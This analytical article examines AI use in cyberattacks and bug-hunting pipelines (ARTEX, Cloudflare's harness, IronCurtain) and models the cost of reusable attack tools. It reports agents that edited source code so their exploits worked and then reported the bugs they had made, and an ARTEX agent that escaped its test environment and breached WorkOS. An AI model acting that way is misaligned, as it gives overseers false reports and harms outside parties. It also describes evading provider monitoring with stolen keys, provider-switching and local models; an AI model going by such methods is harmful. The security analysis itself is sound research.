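Anthropic goes further, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It cites the hacktivist, who got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. But Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. Amazon's case qualifies that claim, because Amazon also recorded what happened when the attacker met competent defences. AI let that attacker reach far more victims than before, but the attacker mostly failed against harder targets.

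Better code also did not mean more damage. The crude FortiGate tool helped someone work through real organisations' networks, and auto_scan produced thousands of working credentials with a method simple enough for a junior programmer to describe. Both attackers depended on careless victims, who are common.

### Reusable tools and throwaway scripts

AI-written code can be used in an attack without becoming a reusable tool. Gambit also found that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code to break into six organisations in June 2026. Claude wrote scripts and commands during the intrusions, ranked one victim's databases by importance and created the backups that the attacker wanted to steal. At an Australian energy utility, it downloaded a firewall's settings, edited them and uploaded the new version, after which the firewall became unreachable.

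Those edited settings were useless anywhere else. This was a direct attack, and the operator needed Claude again for the next victim. Anthropic describes a similar pattern among data thieves linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The operators set a general goal, and the AI explores the victim's systems, writes a script, runs it and repeats until it reaches the goal. The operators may never understand those systems or read the scripts.

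The French-speaking hacktivist produced both kinds of code. One was a scanner that looked for exposed AI keys in publicly available software packages, tested them and spread later AI use across the keys that worked. It could run against any number of packages. The other was a webshell, a small hidden program for controlling a web server remotely, which the hacktivist wrote on the spot for one victim after finding a way to upload files. A count of malicious programs written with AI would not distinguish the reusable scanner from the webshell written for one victim.

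An operation that Google described in September 2026 is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for targets and took thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that the attacker managed to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign in less than six hours.

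The speed is impressive, but the agents followed playbooks, which are text files of instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker had prepared these in advance. If so, the six hours leaves out the time spent writing and testing them.

The agents also fixed errors during the campaign without an operator. If the attacker had lost access to the chatbot halfway through, the scans already running might have finished, but nothing would have repaired the ones that failed. The operation is therefore closer to a pipeline than to a model-free tool. The playbooks are its most reusable part because other agents could follow them against new targets, but the playbooks can't run without agents.

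Attackers may use a model to maintain malware that runs without one. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Copies already on victims' machines needed no model, but the group kept using one to rebuild its tools so they would last longer.

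### How good the evidence is

The companies reached their conclusions from very different material:

| Tool | Source | Main evidence that AI wrote it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoidLink | Check Point Research | leaked plans, the AI assistant's notes, file dates | "clear evidence" |
| FortiGate reconnaissance tool | AWS | code style, with AI-generated attack plans on the same server | "clear indicators" |
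| auto_scan | Help Net Security, on Gambit's research | instructions given to Codex | reported as fact |
| Login exploit | Google Threat Intelligence Group | code style, a made-up severity score | "high confidence" |
| WordPress exploit | Anthropic | the provider's own view of Claude's use | reported as fact |

Style is the weakest of these. Google describes the login script's textbook layout as typical of the data that models learn from, but people wrote most of that data, so a human exploit writer could use the same layout. Beginners also add comments that only repeat a function's name. A made-up severity score is stronger evidence, because a human attacker has little reason to invent one.

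Google found another good clue to AI use in CANFAIL, malware that attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in its source code describe certain blocks as unused. Google infers that the attacker asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious code, and that the model added the comments. A person writing filler as a disguise would be unlikely to label it as unused.

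A lack of such clues doesn't prove much either. Check Point's analysts studied VoidLink closely and took it for the work of expert developers until they found the leaked files. Check Point Research's annual AI security report for 2026 warns that AI's involvement is often invisible in the finished product. Analysts who rely on style will tend to miss AI users who tidy up their code.

Carelessness also affects which cases come to light. VoidLink's developer left a directory open, and the FortiGate attacker stored plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle*, a summary of Gambit's three cases, also mentions operational security mistakes. The known cases therefore can't show how common AI-built tools are, and they probably make the builders look less competent than they are on average. Check Point asks how many other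 sophisticated frameworks were built this way and left no trace, but nobody has a good estimate.

AI companies can avoid part of this problem because they see the build phase directly when an attacker uses their model. But each company sees only its own customers, and the FortiGate attacker used at least two providers. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware would not show up in any provider's records.

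The accounts can also differ on basic facts, such as who carried out the six-hour operation. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a group known for tampering with open-source software packages. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider mention only a suspected financially motivated attacker. The attacker's identity matters for judging what AI contributed, because TeamPCP had been attacking software packages since March 2026 and would have brought considerable experience of its own.

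The companies publishing these reports also have a commercial interest in them. Check Point and Gambit sell security. Amazon's report recommends several of its own security services, and Google's promotes its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Check Point's claim that VoidLink opens a new era of AI-generated malware therefore deserves more caution than the file dates and line counts it reports, which are specific enough for others to dispute. Amazon's account of an attacker who kept failing is easier to believe, because a company selling protection gains little by describing an intruder whom ordinary patches and closed ports kept out.

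## Pipelines that work with any AI model

Most known attack tools written with AI run without a model, so they can't adapt to anything their author didn't foresee. A pipeline that works with any model can adapt, and an operator who loses one account can connect a different model and carry on. Security teams built the best-documented pipelines to find flaws in software. Since at least August 2026, attackers have also used one called ARTEX to break into organisations around the world.

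### What the pipeline stores

Most pipelines have similar parts. A coordinator decides what to try next and assigns the work. Specialised agents each do one narrow job, such as mapping a program's structure or attacking one part of it. These agents can all be the same model with different instructions. They use conventional tools, such as compilers and network scanners, and write what they learn to a shared record. A verification step tests each claimed finding before anyone acts on it.

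The record matters because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and retains nothing from one session to the next. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the company's first attempt to search its own code for flaws with a model. ("Harness" here means the whole pipeline, not a fuzz harness.) After about an hour the context window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had found earlier, and a crash meant starting again. The engineers moved everything the agents learned into a database outside the model, and they now keep each agent's use of its context window below a quarter.

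A model that joins halfway through can use the record to continue work it would otherwise have no information about. Cloudflare's pipeline gives it a description of the target's structure, the findings so far, and a grid showing which kinds of attack the agents have tried on which parts of the code. IronCurtain, a pipeline by the security researcher Niels Provos, keeps a journal that agents can add to but not rewrite. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, ARTEX keeps a map of the victim's domains, servers and services, linked to a second map of each goal, the steps taken towards it and the flaws found.

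The pipeline also stores instructions that apply to any target. Cloudflare started with about 450 lines of them, covering attackers' likely aims and common types of bug, and kept them nearly unchanged in the full system. It considers them the most valuable part. Anyone who copies a pipeline gets these instructions, while the record of a particular target is useful only to people interested in that target.

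### Pipelines that look for flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. Team Atlanta won the final in 2025 and released its system as open source, in line with the rules. For fuzzing, the system has six modules that generate inputs and rely on AI to different degrees. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes the module that relies on AI most.

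MLLA has five agents. One picks out the functions that handle untrusted input, and two work out how functions connect across the codebase. A fourth judges whether suspicious code is exploitable and what an input must look like to reach it. The fifth writes a Python program that produces such inputs.

In the competition, this helped with Apache Tika, a document-processing library that had just added support for a 3D design format. Each file in that format is a zip archive containing several linked XML files. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random nearly always breaks the archive or the XML, so Tika rejects the file before reaching the code where the flaw might be. A generator like those MLLA writes builds a valid archive, calculates its checksums and varies only the parts that might trigger the flaw.

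Once written, the generator can produce thousands of inputs without a model, and an ordinary fuzzer then varies them further. MLLA needs a model to run, but the small tools it produces do not. They resemble ELFuzz's generators, except that ELFuzz selects for generators that cover as much code as possible, while MLLA targets one suspected flaw.

MLLA helped find at least seven vulnerabilities in the final. Team Atlanta had switched off its own logging to save money, so it worked out this number from the organisers' logs and can't say exactly what MLLA contributed. The team reports that in internal tests MLLA often reached complex flaws that no other module could, but gives no figures.

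Cloudflare took about six weeks to turn its first set of instructions into a pipeline that could scan 128 code repositories. Cloudflare built it mainly because a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and tended to find the simpler ones.

Much of the engineering deals with false findings. Agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Now an agent must state who the attacker would be and which boundary the flaw lets them cross, and supply a test that triggers the flaw in the original code. Ordinary software checks that the files cited in the report exist. A separate agent, which cannot report findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Later, a different model judges the remaining findings again, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

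By June 2026 the agents had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanning system brought the pool to 13,841. After removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 that were low-risk or belonged to the wrong repository, the pipeline passed 7,245 to engineering teams. That number counts findings the pipeline marked as ready, not bugs that engineers have confirmed. Cloudflare makes no claim about how many bugs the pipeline misses, since nobody has a complete list to compare with, but repeat runs keep finding new ones.

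Cloudflare also gave the agents Semgrep, a static checker, but they never used it in a month of runs. Instead, they read the code, compiled pieces of it and tried to crash them. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that a model won't necessarily use the conventional tools it is given.

Cloudflare can swap the model without breaking its pipeline, but the results change. It uses whichever leading model is best at the time, and reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target. An agent that notices something interesting outside its task can also start a sibling agent to investigate it. Depending on the model, these investigations make up anywhere from almost none to about a fifth of the tasks. Swapping models can also be useful because a second model may find bugs the first one missed.

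Microsoft has gone further in mixing models. Its internal system, MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New Agentic AI Security Multi-Model Defense System* (2026) reports that MDASH helped find 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, though that score is for the whole system rather than any one model in it. The teams that build Windows, Azure and Microsoft's identity services have since begun using MDASH regularly.

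### Does the pipeline matter more than the model?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that had found decades-old flaws in widely used software. In an article published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Provos argues that the model gets too much credit and that the ability to find such flaws lies in the software that coordinates a model's work. He reports reproducing Anthropic's findings, and discovering new flaws, with models anyone can buy access to. He also used GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, which its developer, Z.AI, publishes for others to run.

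IronCurtain's coordinator reads only the journal, not the target's code, to decide which specialist agent to call next. The agents read the code to form a theory and then test it, starting with a small program that runs a single function. They move up to testing several components together, and then to a complete virtual machine, only when the theory requires it.

The evidence comes from a few quite different runs:

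| Target | Model and software | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's network code | Sonnet 4.6 in IronCurtain | identified the flaw by reading, without proof | Provos chose code he knew to contain it |
| The same OpenBSD code | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | proof that the flaw crashes the system | some manual steering |
| A media framework | Opus 4.6 in IronCurtain | a new vulnerability | some guidance with the final proof |
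| A widely used library | GLM 5.1 in IronCurtain | a new flaw, 18 years old | none reported for the discovery; guided analysis of its severity with Opus 4.7 |

The OpenBSD result is limited evidence about the pipeline. Anthropic had already announced the flaw, and Provos knew the code well because he had added it to OpenBSD in 1998. Pointing a model at one component known to be faulty removes much of the difficulty, which is working out where to look in a whole operating system. The proof also came from a session outside IronCurtain. The model's work was still impressive, as it narrowed the trigger down to a difference of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion.

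The GLM run is better evidence. Provos left IronCurtain unchanged but redirected its requests from Anthropic's models to GLM, which then found a previously unreported flaw. This shows that an open-weight model can make a serious discovery inside a good pipeline. But the library was also a new target, and may have been easier than the others. Provos doesn't report how often his runs found nothing. He also withheld the names of the affected projects while their maintainers prepared fixes, as is normal, so outsiders couldn't check the findings when the article appeared.

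Provos did not run the same models on the same code without IronCurtain, so his results don't show how much the pipeline added. He also did not run Mythos Preview on his targets, so it is unclear how far behind it the other models still were. His results do show that the model matters. A smaller model distilled from Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow at all, and he used a stronger model than GLM to analyse the new flaw's severity. Provos accepts that a model has to be good enough to begin with, but argues that ordinary commercial models have now reached that level.

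These pipelines use many tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. A run on a medium-sized codebase took about 10 million tokens, which cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM, a weaker model, averaged 27 million over five runs because it needed more attempts to reach the same conclusion. Its lower price per token would still keep the cost close to Sonnet's, at about $38 if all the tokens were charged at Z.AI's list price for new input, although repeated input costs less and output costs more.

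Better-controlled evidence comes from fuzzing, where QuartetFuzz lost few working harnesses when its researchers swapped in a weaker model. To show that the pipeline narrowed the gap between the two models, they would also need to know how large the gap is without the pipeline, but they tested a simpler set-up only with Claude models.

Good pipelines probably narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. They take over work that weaker models do badly, such as keeping track of a long investigation, and they catch many of the mistakes. But the effect probably varies a lot with the task, because record-keeping won't help a model that can't recognise the flaw when it reads the code.

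### ARTEX and the copies nobody could withdraw

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on July 26, 2026. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

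Microsoft published an analysis of ARTEX's design on November 25. The operator sets a target, and one model divides the job into objectives that ARTEX can check. A planner agent reads the stored record and issues a short instruction, which a worker agent carries out with existing hacking tools. The worker records the result, and the cycle repeats until ARTEX reaches the goal or a set limit. A reporter agent then writes up the steps. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese account of the analysis, adds that ARTEX can switch to another provider automatically when one account runs out of quota.

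ARTEX has no model of its own, so each intrusion is a direct attack by whichever model the operator has connected. The reusable part is ARTEX itself, which the operator can also pass on to others.

On October 7 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company. The developer denied any involvement and removed the code from GitHub the next day. The developer also said there would be no more public versions or maintenance because of the misuse, in a statement quoted in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026).

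By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, copies that their owners can change independently. Many forks are never touched again, so this is a poor guide to the number of users, but other people could still get the code from any of them. The company Infrawatch later counted more than 130 variants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Infrawatch also saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, about a month after the withdrawal. That same month, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version, ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

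The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control it, open to the public internet, and the FBI thought the true number of installations was probably much higher. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* notes that the news site The Record traced the figure to the company Censys. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports a similar count from Check Point Research, which found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX console at some time, 1,608 of which were still publicly accessible.

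An open ARTEX console may belong to a company testing its own systems or a researcher experimenting with the tool, rather than an attacker. One researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX when an agent escaped its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. WorkOS has since started using ARTEX on its own systems.

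There is plenty of other evidence of attacks, though. By November, Microsoft had seen state-sponsored and financially motivated groups use ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists six of them, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group best known for spying on telephone companies, and two groups tied to North Korea. Such groups can build their own tools, so their interest in a free one suggests it saves them substantial work.

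### Which models attackers connect

The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on ARTEX installations controlled by attackers. It attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

This is some evidence that a pipeline lets attackers make do with cheaper models, but not that it makes those models as good as the best ones. Attackers may be choosing them because they cost less and comply with more requests, and accepting worse results. The targets matter too, because finding a leaked password and trying it takes much less skill than finding an 18-year-old flaw in a well-tested library.

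Attackers can also avoid the cost of using AI models by stealing access to them. Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoy systems, which imitate popular AI services, received requests from ARTEX agents. In the largest campaign, the agents stole keys for AI models and used them to access the models they needed to find more keys. An operator with a supply of stolen keys has little reason to worry about token use or the loss of any one account.

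The requests that reached Amazon's decoys contained the agents' records of their campaigns. Any pipeline that depends on outside models has this weakness, because it must send the model some information about the campaign to get useful help, and whoever answers the request can read it. A provider can therefore observe part of the run phase, unless the operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

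### Familiar techniques, used faster

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which relies on tools and methods that penetration testers already use. In a November 30 alert quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that such frameworks generally do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. They do change the speed of attacks and the number of organisations an attacker can reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the targets are easy ones, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

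In one case Microsoft describes, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to taking data from the cloud storage where a victim kept keys and passwords. In several other cases, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it.

But Storm-0940 also failed often. Over five days in October, its systems tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. More than 151,000 logins failed and Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. The group succeeded through other methods, including using login credentials stolen from a supplier.

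That supplier was ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service had access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. The FBI wrote that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customer organisations. Microsoft, in a post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, says only that the group used ARTEX to try to sign in to that many, and that most of its wider targeting failed. Microsoft had the login records, so its more limited claim is safer to rely on.

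This activity is easy to notice. ARTEX doesn't disguise its traffic by default, and its agents produce bursts of varied requests. The British NCSC said that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and touch almost everything they find, so decoys catch them well. It also warned that later versions may be quieter. But Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour.

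People still direct some of these campaigns. CrowdStrike studied a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and confirmed that the attackers had taken further action after breaking in at nine of them. A human operator used their judgement to steer the agents at the key decisions, so this case can't support the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, though the warning may well be right about easy targets.

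Google's threat researchers call the current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats ARTEX as one of a group of "agentic offensive frameworks", most of which began as legitimate testing software. Google came across another, Cairn, while responding to intrusions, and CISA names it in its alert. Public accounts of Cairn are too sparse to compare its design or results with ARTEX's.

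### Who wrote these pipelines

People say they built most of these pipelines. Team Atlanta describes MLLA as its own work, and Provos says he designed IronCurtain. Mohammad Osama developed HexStrike, a 2025 framework that connects AI models to about 150 security tools. Attackers were soon discussing how to use it against new flaws, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. Cloudflare explains in detail how its pipeline works but doesn't say how much of the code a model wrote.

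The Record identified Autumn-27 as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), from the partisan news site Freedom Bunker, relays ThreatBook's explanation that ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers. Neither account mentions a model writing the code, and no other source shows that one did, though Li may have used a coding assistant without anyone reporting it. ARTEX is therefore good evidence of how a pipeline that works with any model spreads and persists after its developer withdraws it, but it isn't evidence that models can build one.

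Other cases make it plausible that they can. A model wrote nearly all of VoidLink. The attacker in Google's six-hour case assembled a set of agents from a coding chatbot, although nobody has reported who or what wrote the agents' instructions.

Models also write parts of the pipelines they work in. MLLA's fifth agent writes the generators. In Cloudflare's pipeline, one agent invents new attack categories for each codebase, and another rewrites the instructions for later tasks after seeing which earlier ones failed. When agents ask for a tool they lack, a coding agent can sometimes rebuild their working environment to include it. Cloudflare's engineers still check whether changes to the instructions make the agents cover more of the code, using a repository reserved for testing.

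## When a reusable tool is worth more than a direct attack

Someone who wants to break into many systems, or check them for flaws, can have a model work on each one directly or have it write a reusable tool first. Writing the tool costs money before it finds anything. Whether it pays off depends on how many targets there are, how often the tool succeeds, and how much it would cost to have a model do the same work directly.

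### The break-even point

Let n be the number of targets and d the cost of having a model work directly on one of them. Direct work on all of them costs n × d. A tool costs B to build, including failed drafts and testing, and r to run on each target, for a total of B + n × r. As long as d is more than r, the tool is cheaper once

n > B / (d − r)

The bottom of the fraction is what the tool saves on each target.

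In an invented example, a tool costs $5,000 to build and $10 per target to run, while direct work costs $200 per target. The tool saves $190 per target, so it is cheaper overall from 27 targets. If the cost of direct work falls to $20 per target, the tool saves only $10 per target and breaks even at 500 targets.

People estimated the cost of automated bug-finding in a similar way before models could write the tools. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of how teams search for vulnerabilities, describes automated bug-finding as an up-front cost followed by a search that needs little human help. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* separates the one-time cost of setting up fuzzing from the cost of running it, and adds a cost for managing each bug. The cost of sorting out false alarms is also part of r, and can make up most of it when few of the crashes are real bugs.

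What counts as a target depends on the tool. For an exploit script, each installation of the vulnerable product is a target, and there may be thousands. A fuzz harness fits only one library, so its targets are the releases of that library that someone will test with it. A harness for a library that never changes therefore has few targets, even if many people use the library.

### Counting finds instead of targets

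A tool that takes little effort to run may also find less. Let p be the share of targets on which direct work succeeds, and q the share on which the tool does. The effort per find is then d/p for direct work and (B/n + r)/q for the tool.

Suppose the example has 1,000 targets, and direct work succeeds on 20% of them and the tool on 5%. At $200 per target, direct work costs $1,000 per find. The tool costs $15 per target ($5 to build and $10 to run), or $300 per find. At the lower price of $20 per target, direct work costs $100 per find, while the tool still costs $300.

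The break-even point also changes, because each run of the tool is worth only q/p as much as a direct attempt. The tool is cheaper per find once n > B / (d × q/p − r). If the denominator is zero or negative, the tool is never cheaper per find, no matter how many targets there are.

| | Direct work costs $200 per target | Direct work costs $20 per target |
|---|---|---|
| Tool costs less in total from | 27 targets | 501 targets |
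| Direct cost per find, 1,000 targets | $1,000 | $100 |
| Tool cost per find, 1,000 targets | $300 | $300 |
| Tool costs less per find from | 126 targets | never |

Cheaper models would presumably also make the tool cheaper to build, but that would not be enough here, because running it would still cost $200 per find even if building it cost nothing.

Cost per find is the right measure for a criminal who will take any victim, but not for a spy who wants a particular ministry or a maintainer who wants every bug in one library. In the example, the tool finds about 50 of the flaws and direct work finds about 200. Someone who needs the other 150 has to pay for direct work, though they could run the tool first and use the model only where the tool found nothing.

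The formula also assumes that whoever uses the tool paid to build it. But anyone who copied ARTEX from GitHub paid nothing to build it, and a ransomware developer can spread the cost over many buyers. A tool can therefore be worth building for a group of attackers even if it wouldn't be for one attacker alone.

### A strong builder and a weaker user

The idea that a strong model should build the tool and a weaker one use it comes from outside security. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 three worked examples of a task and had it write a Python function that solved them. GPT-4 then tested the function on three more examples and packaged it with instructions for turning a question into a function call. The much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then read each new question and filled in the function's inputs, and the function calculated the answer.

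The researchers tried this on six kinds of task, with 240 test questions for each. On one task, finding a meeting time that suited everyone, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 18.9% right when it answered directly after seeing a few examples and 100% when it used GPT-4's function. GPT-4 got 55.6% when it answered directly. The gain was smaller on a logic puzzle about the order of five objects, where the function raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% that GPT-4 scored without it.

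Cai and colleagues write the cost of using the strong model for everything as O(nC) and the cost with a tool as O(nc + C), where C is the price of one call to the strong model and c is the price of one call to the weak one. The O notation leaves out constant factors, such as the number of calls it takes to make the tool. Apart from that, the second expression has the same form as B + n × r. GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much per call as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If making a tool took ten GPT-4 calls (an invented figure), then at a price ratio of 15 the tool would be cheaper overall from the eleventh question onward.

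Success depended heavily on which model built the tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five attempts to make a valid tool for the logic puzzle, and in all five for both scheduling and tracking shuffled objects. GPT-4 succeeded three or four times out of five on each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed mainly because it wrote functions so narrow that they might work only on the examples it had seen.

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoning written by GPT-4 instead of a function, and it scored only 36.8% on the logic puzzle. A program from the stronger model seems to have helped the weaker one much more than written reasoning did, at least with the models of 2023.

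A model with many stored tools also has to choose among them. Cai and colleagues had a third model pick the tool for each question, and it was right about 95% of the time, but with only six kinds of task. The survey *LLM With Tools* (2024) warns that this may work less well as the collection grows, and suggests a search system to narrow the choice. It also cites CREATOR, another early tool-making system, as evidence that tools written by models work on similar problems.

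In Cai and colleagues' design, a model still uses the tool, because something has to translate questions from English into function calls. Fuzzers and static checkers take programs as input, so they can run without a model, which is a large part of why r can be so low.

### The case for throwaway code

The $20 column in the table supports an argument against building reusable attack tools. If models are cheap and always available, an attacker can have one write code that fits a single victim exactly, use it once and discard it. A copy recovered from that victim may not help defenders recognise the next attack.

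Attackers already do some of this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's threat report of November 16, 2026 describes ARTEX, Cairn and similar frameworks as all able to generate "single-use payloads on-demand." A year earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware, including a family called PROMPTFLUX, that gets functions from a model while it runs instead of having them built in.

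In the November cases, though, only the payloads are disposable. The framework that plans the attack and requests them is reusable software. Google's observation is therefore good evidence that attackers throw away small pieces of code, but much weaker evidence that they no longer need tools.

Code that is cheap to generate may also not work. After official patches for two flaws in the web language PHP came out on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the security community had to check each one. An attacker who generates code for every victim has the same problem. If direct work cost $20 per target and succeeded on 5% of them instead of 20%, each find would cost $400, more than with the tool.

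The objection also depends on what the tool costs to run. Ten dollars might pay for a long fuzzing run, but a scanner that sends one request to each address costs almost nothing. With r at $1 and 10,000 targets, the tool in the example would cost $30 per find, compared with $100 for direct work at the lower price.

### When the model is not always at hand

An attacker who relies on throwaway code has to use the model again for every victim, so this approach is much less attractive when access to the model is expensive, monitored or likely to end.

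In September 2026 Google called the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 10 million tokens that one IronCurtain run used would cost $1 to $250, so both direct prices in the example are realistic. When attackers steal the access themselves, the victim pays, and Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day.

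Stolen access may not last, however. In one case a botnet, a network of hacked machines, used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before it lost access. That would have ended a campaign of direct attacks, but millions of calls are enough to build many tools. An attacker who expects to be cut off therefore has good reason to use the time to write code that will keep working afterwards.

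Some attackers seem to be stockpiling exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks this gave the group a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI.

Monitoring can also catch attackers while they are building a tool. A Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated framework for attacking networks, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the group was still trying to build it.

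Attackers have ways around all three limits. Another Chinese espionage group used a program called CC Switch to move between Claude, Gemini and Codex, so it did not depend on any one provider. A third, which Google tracks as UNC6508, ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into, according to ITPro. The victims could still have discovered and removed the model. An attacker with a good open-weight model on private hardware does not depend on a provider at all and pays only for the machines and electricity.

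The case for throwaway code is strongest for that attacker, and it will get stronger as open-weight models improve. Reusable tools would still be better for simple work on huge numbers of targets, where even a cheap model costs far more per target than an ordinary program.

### Why a tool finds less over time

The formulas treat q as fixed, but a tool usually finds less the longer people use it on the same software.

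The best-known evidence on fuzzers comes from *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), which used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. With twice the machines, a team can find all the known bugs in half the time. But it might have to double its machines for each additional bug it wants to find in the original time, so five more bugs would take 32 times as many machines.

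Some bugs are much harder to trigger than others. If each random input has a chance h of triggering a bug, the chance that m inputs will find it is 1 − (1 − h)^m. Ten million inputs will almost certainly find a bug that one input in a million triggers, but they have only about a 1% chance of finding a bug that one in a billion triggers. A fuzzer therefore finds the easy bugs early and then spends most of its time on inputs that show nothing new.

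Böhme and Falk recorded ordinary fuzzing runs instead of running these experiments on hundreds of machines. They then divided the times, assuming that twice as many machines would do exactly the same work twice as fast. Their finding about known bugs is therefore close to an assumption. The finding about new bugs is more informative because it comes from how rarely they appeared as the runs went on, and real machines, which have to coordinate, would do worse.

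The pattern isn't perfectly regular. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. But in the XML library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly rose late in the run, and a three-month run confirmed this second phase of growth.

Böhme and Falk's result is also about running the same fuzzer for longer. A new harness can reach code that the old one never touched, which is how OSS-Fuzz-Gen found bugs in heavily fuzzed projects. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new AI model similarly exposes flaws that earlier tools could not find, so discovery never finishes. AISLE is a security vendor and benefits from that conclusion, but the record of OSS-Fuzz also supports it. Keeping up the yield therefore requires returning to the build phase from time to time, so B usually recurs.

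Exploits lose value when owners install patches. If the tool in the example is an exploit script and patching reduces its success rate from 5% to 1%, the cost per find rises from $300 to $1,500, more than the $200 per target for direct work.

The tool could never find some flaws, such as the logic errors that fuzzers miss. CSET notes that some of these appear only when an application interacts with other systems. A model working directly has a better chance of finding them, though Google says the best models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

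CSET also points out that most vulnerabilities discovered each year are variants of known patterns, which makes this limitation less serious. A checker for one known mistake can stay useful for years if programmers keep making it.

Attackers have also tried reusing knowledge without building it into a program. A public add-on for Claude Code contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google says the add-on helps a model notice logic flaws it might otherwise miss. Like the stored instructions in a pipeline that works with any model, the add-on is reusable but only works with a model.

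### Defenders can go first, but patches arrive late

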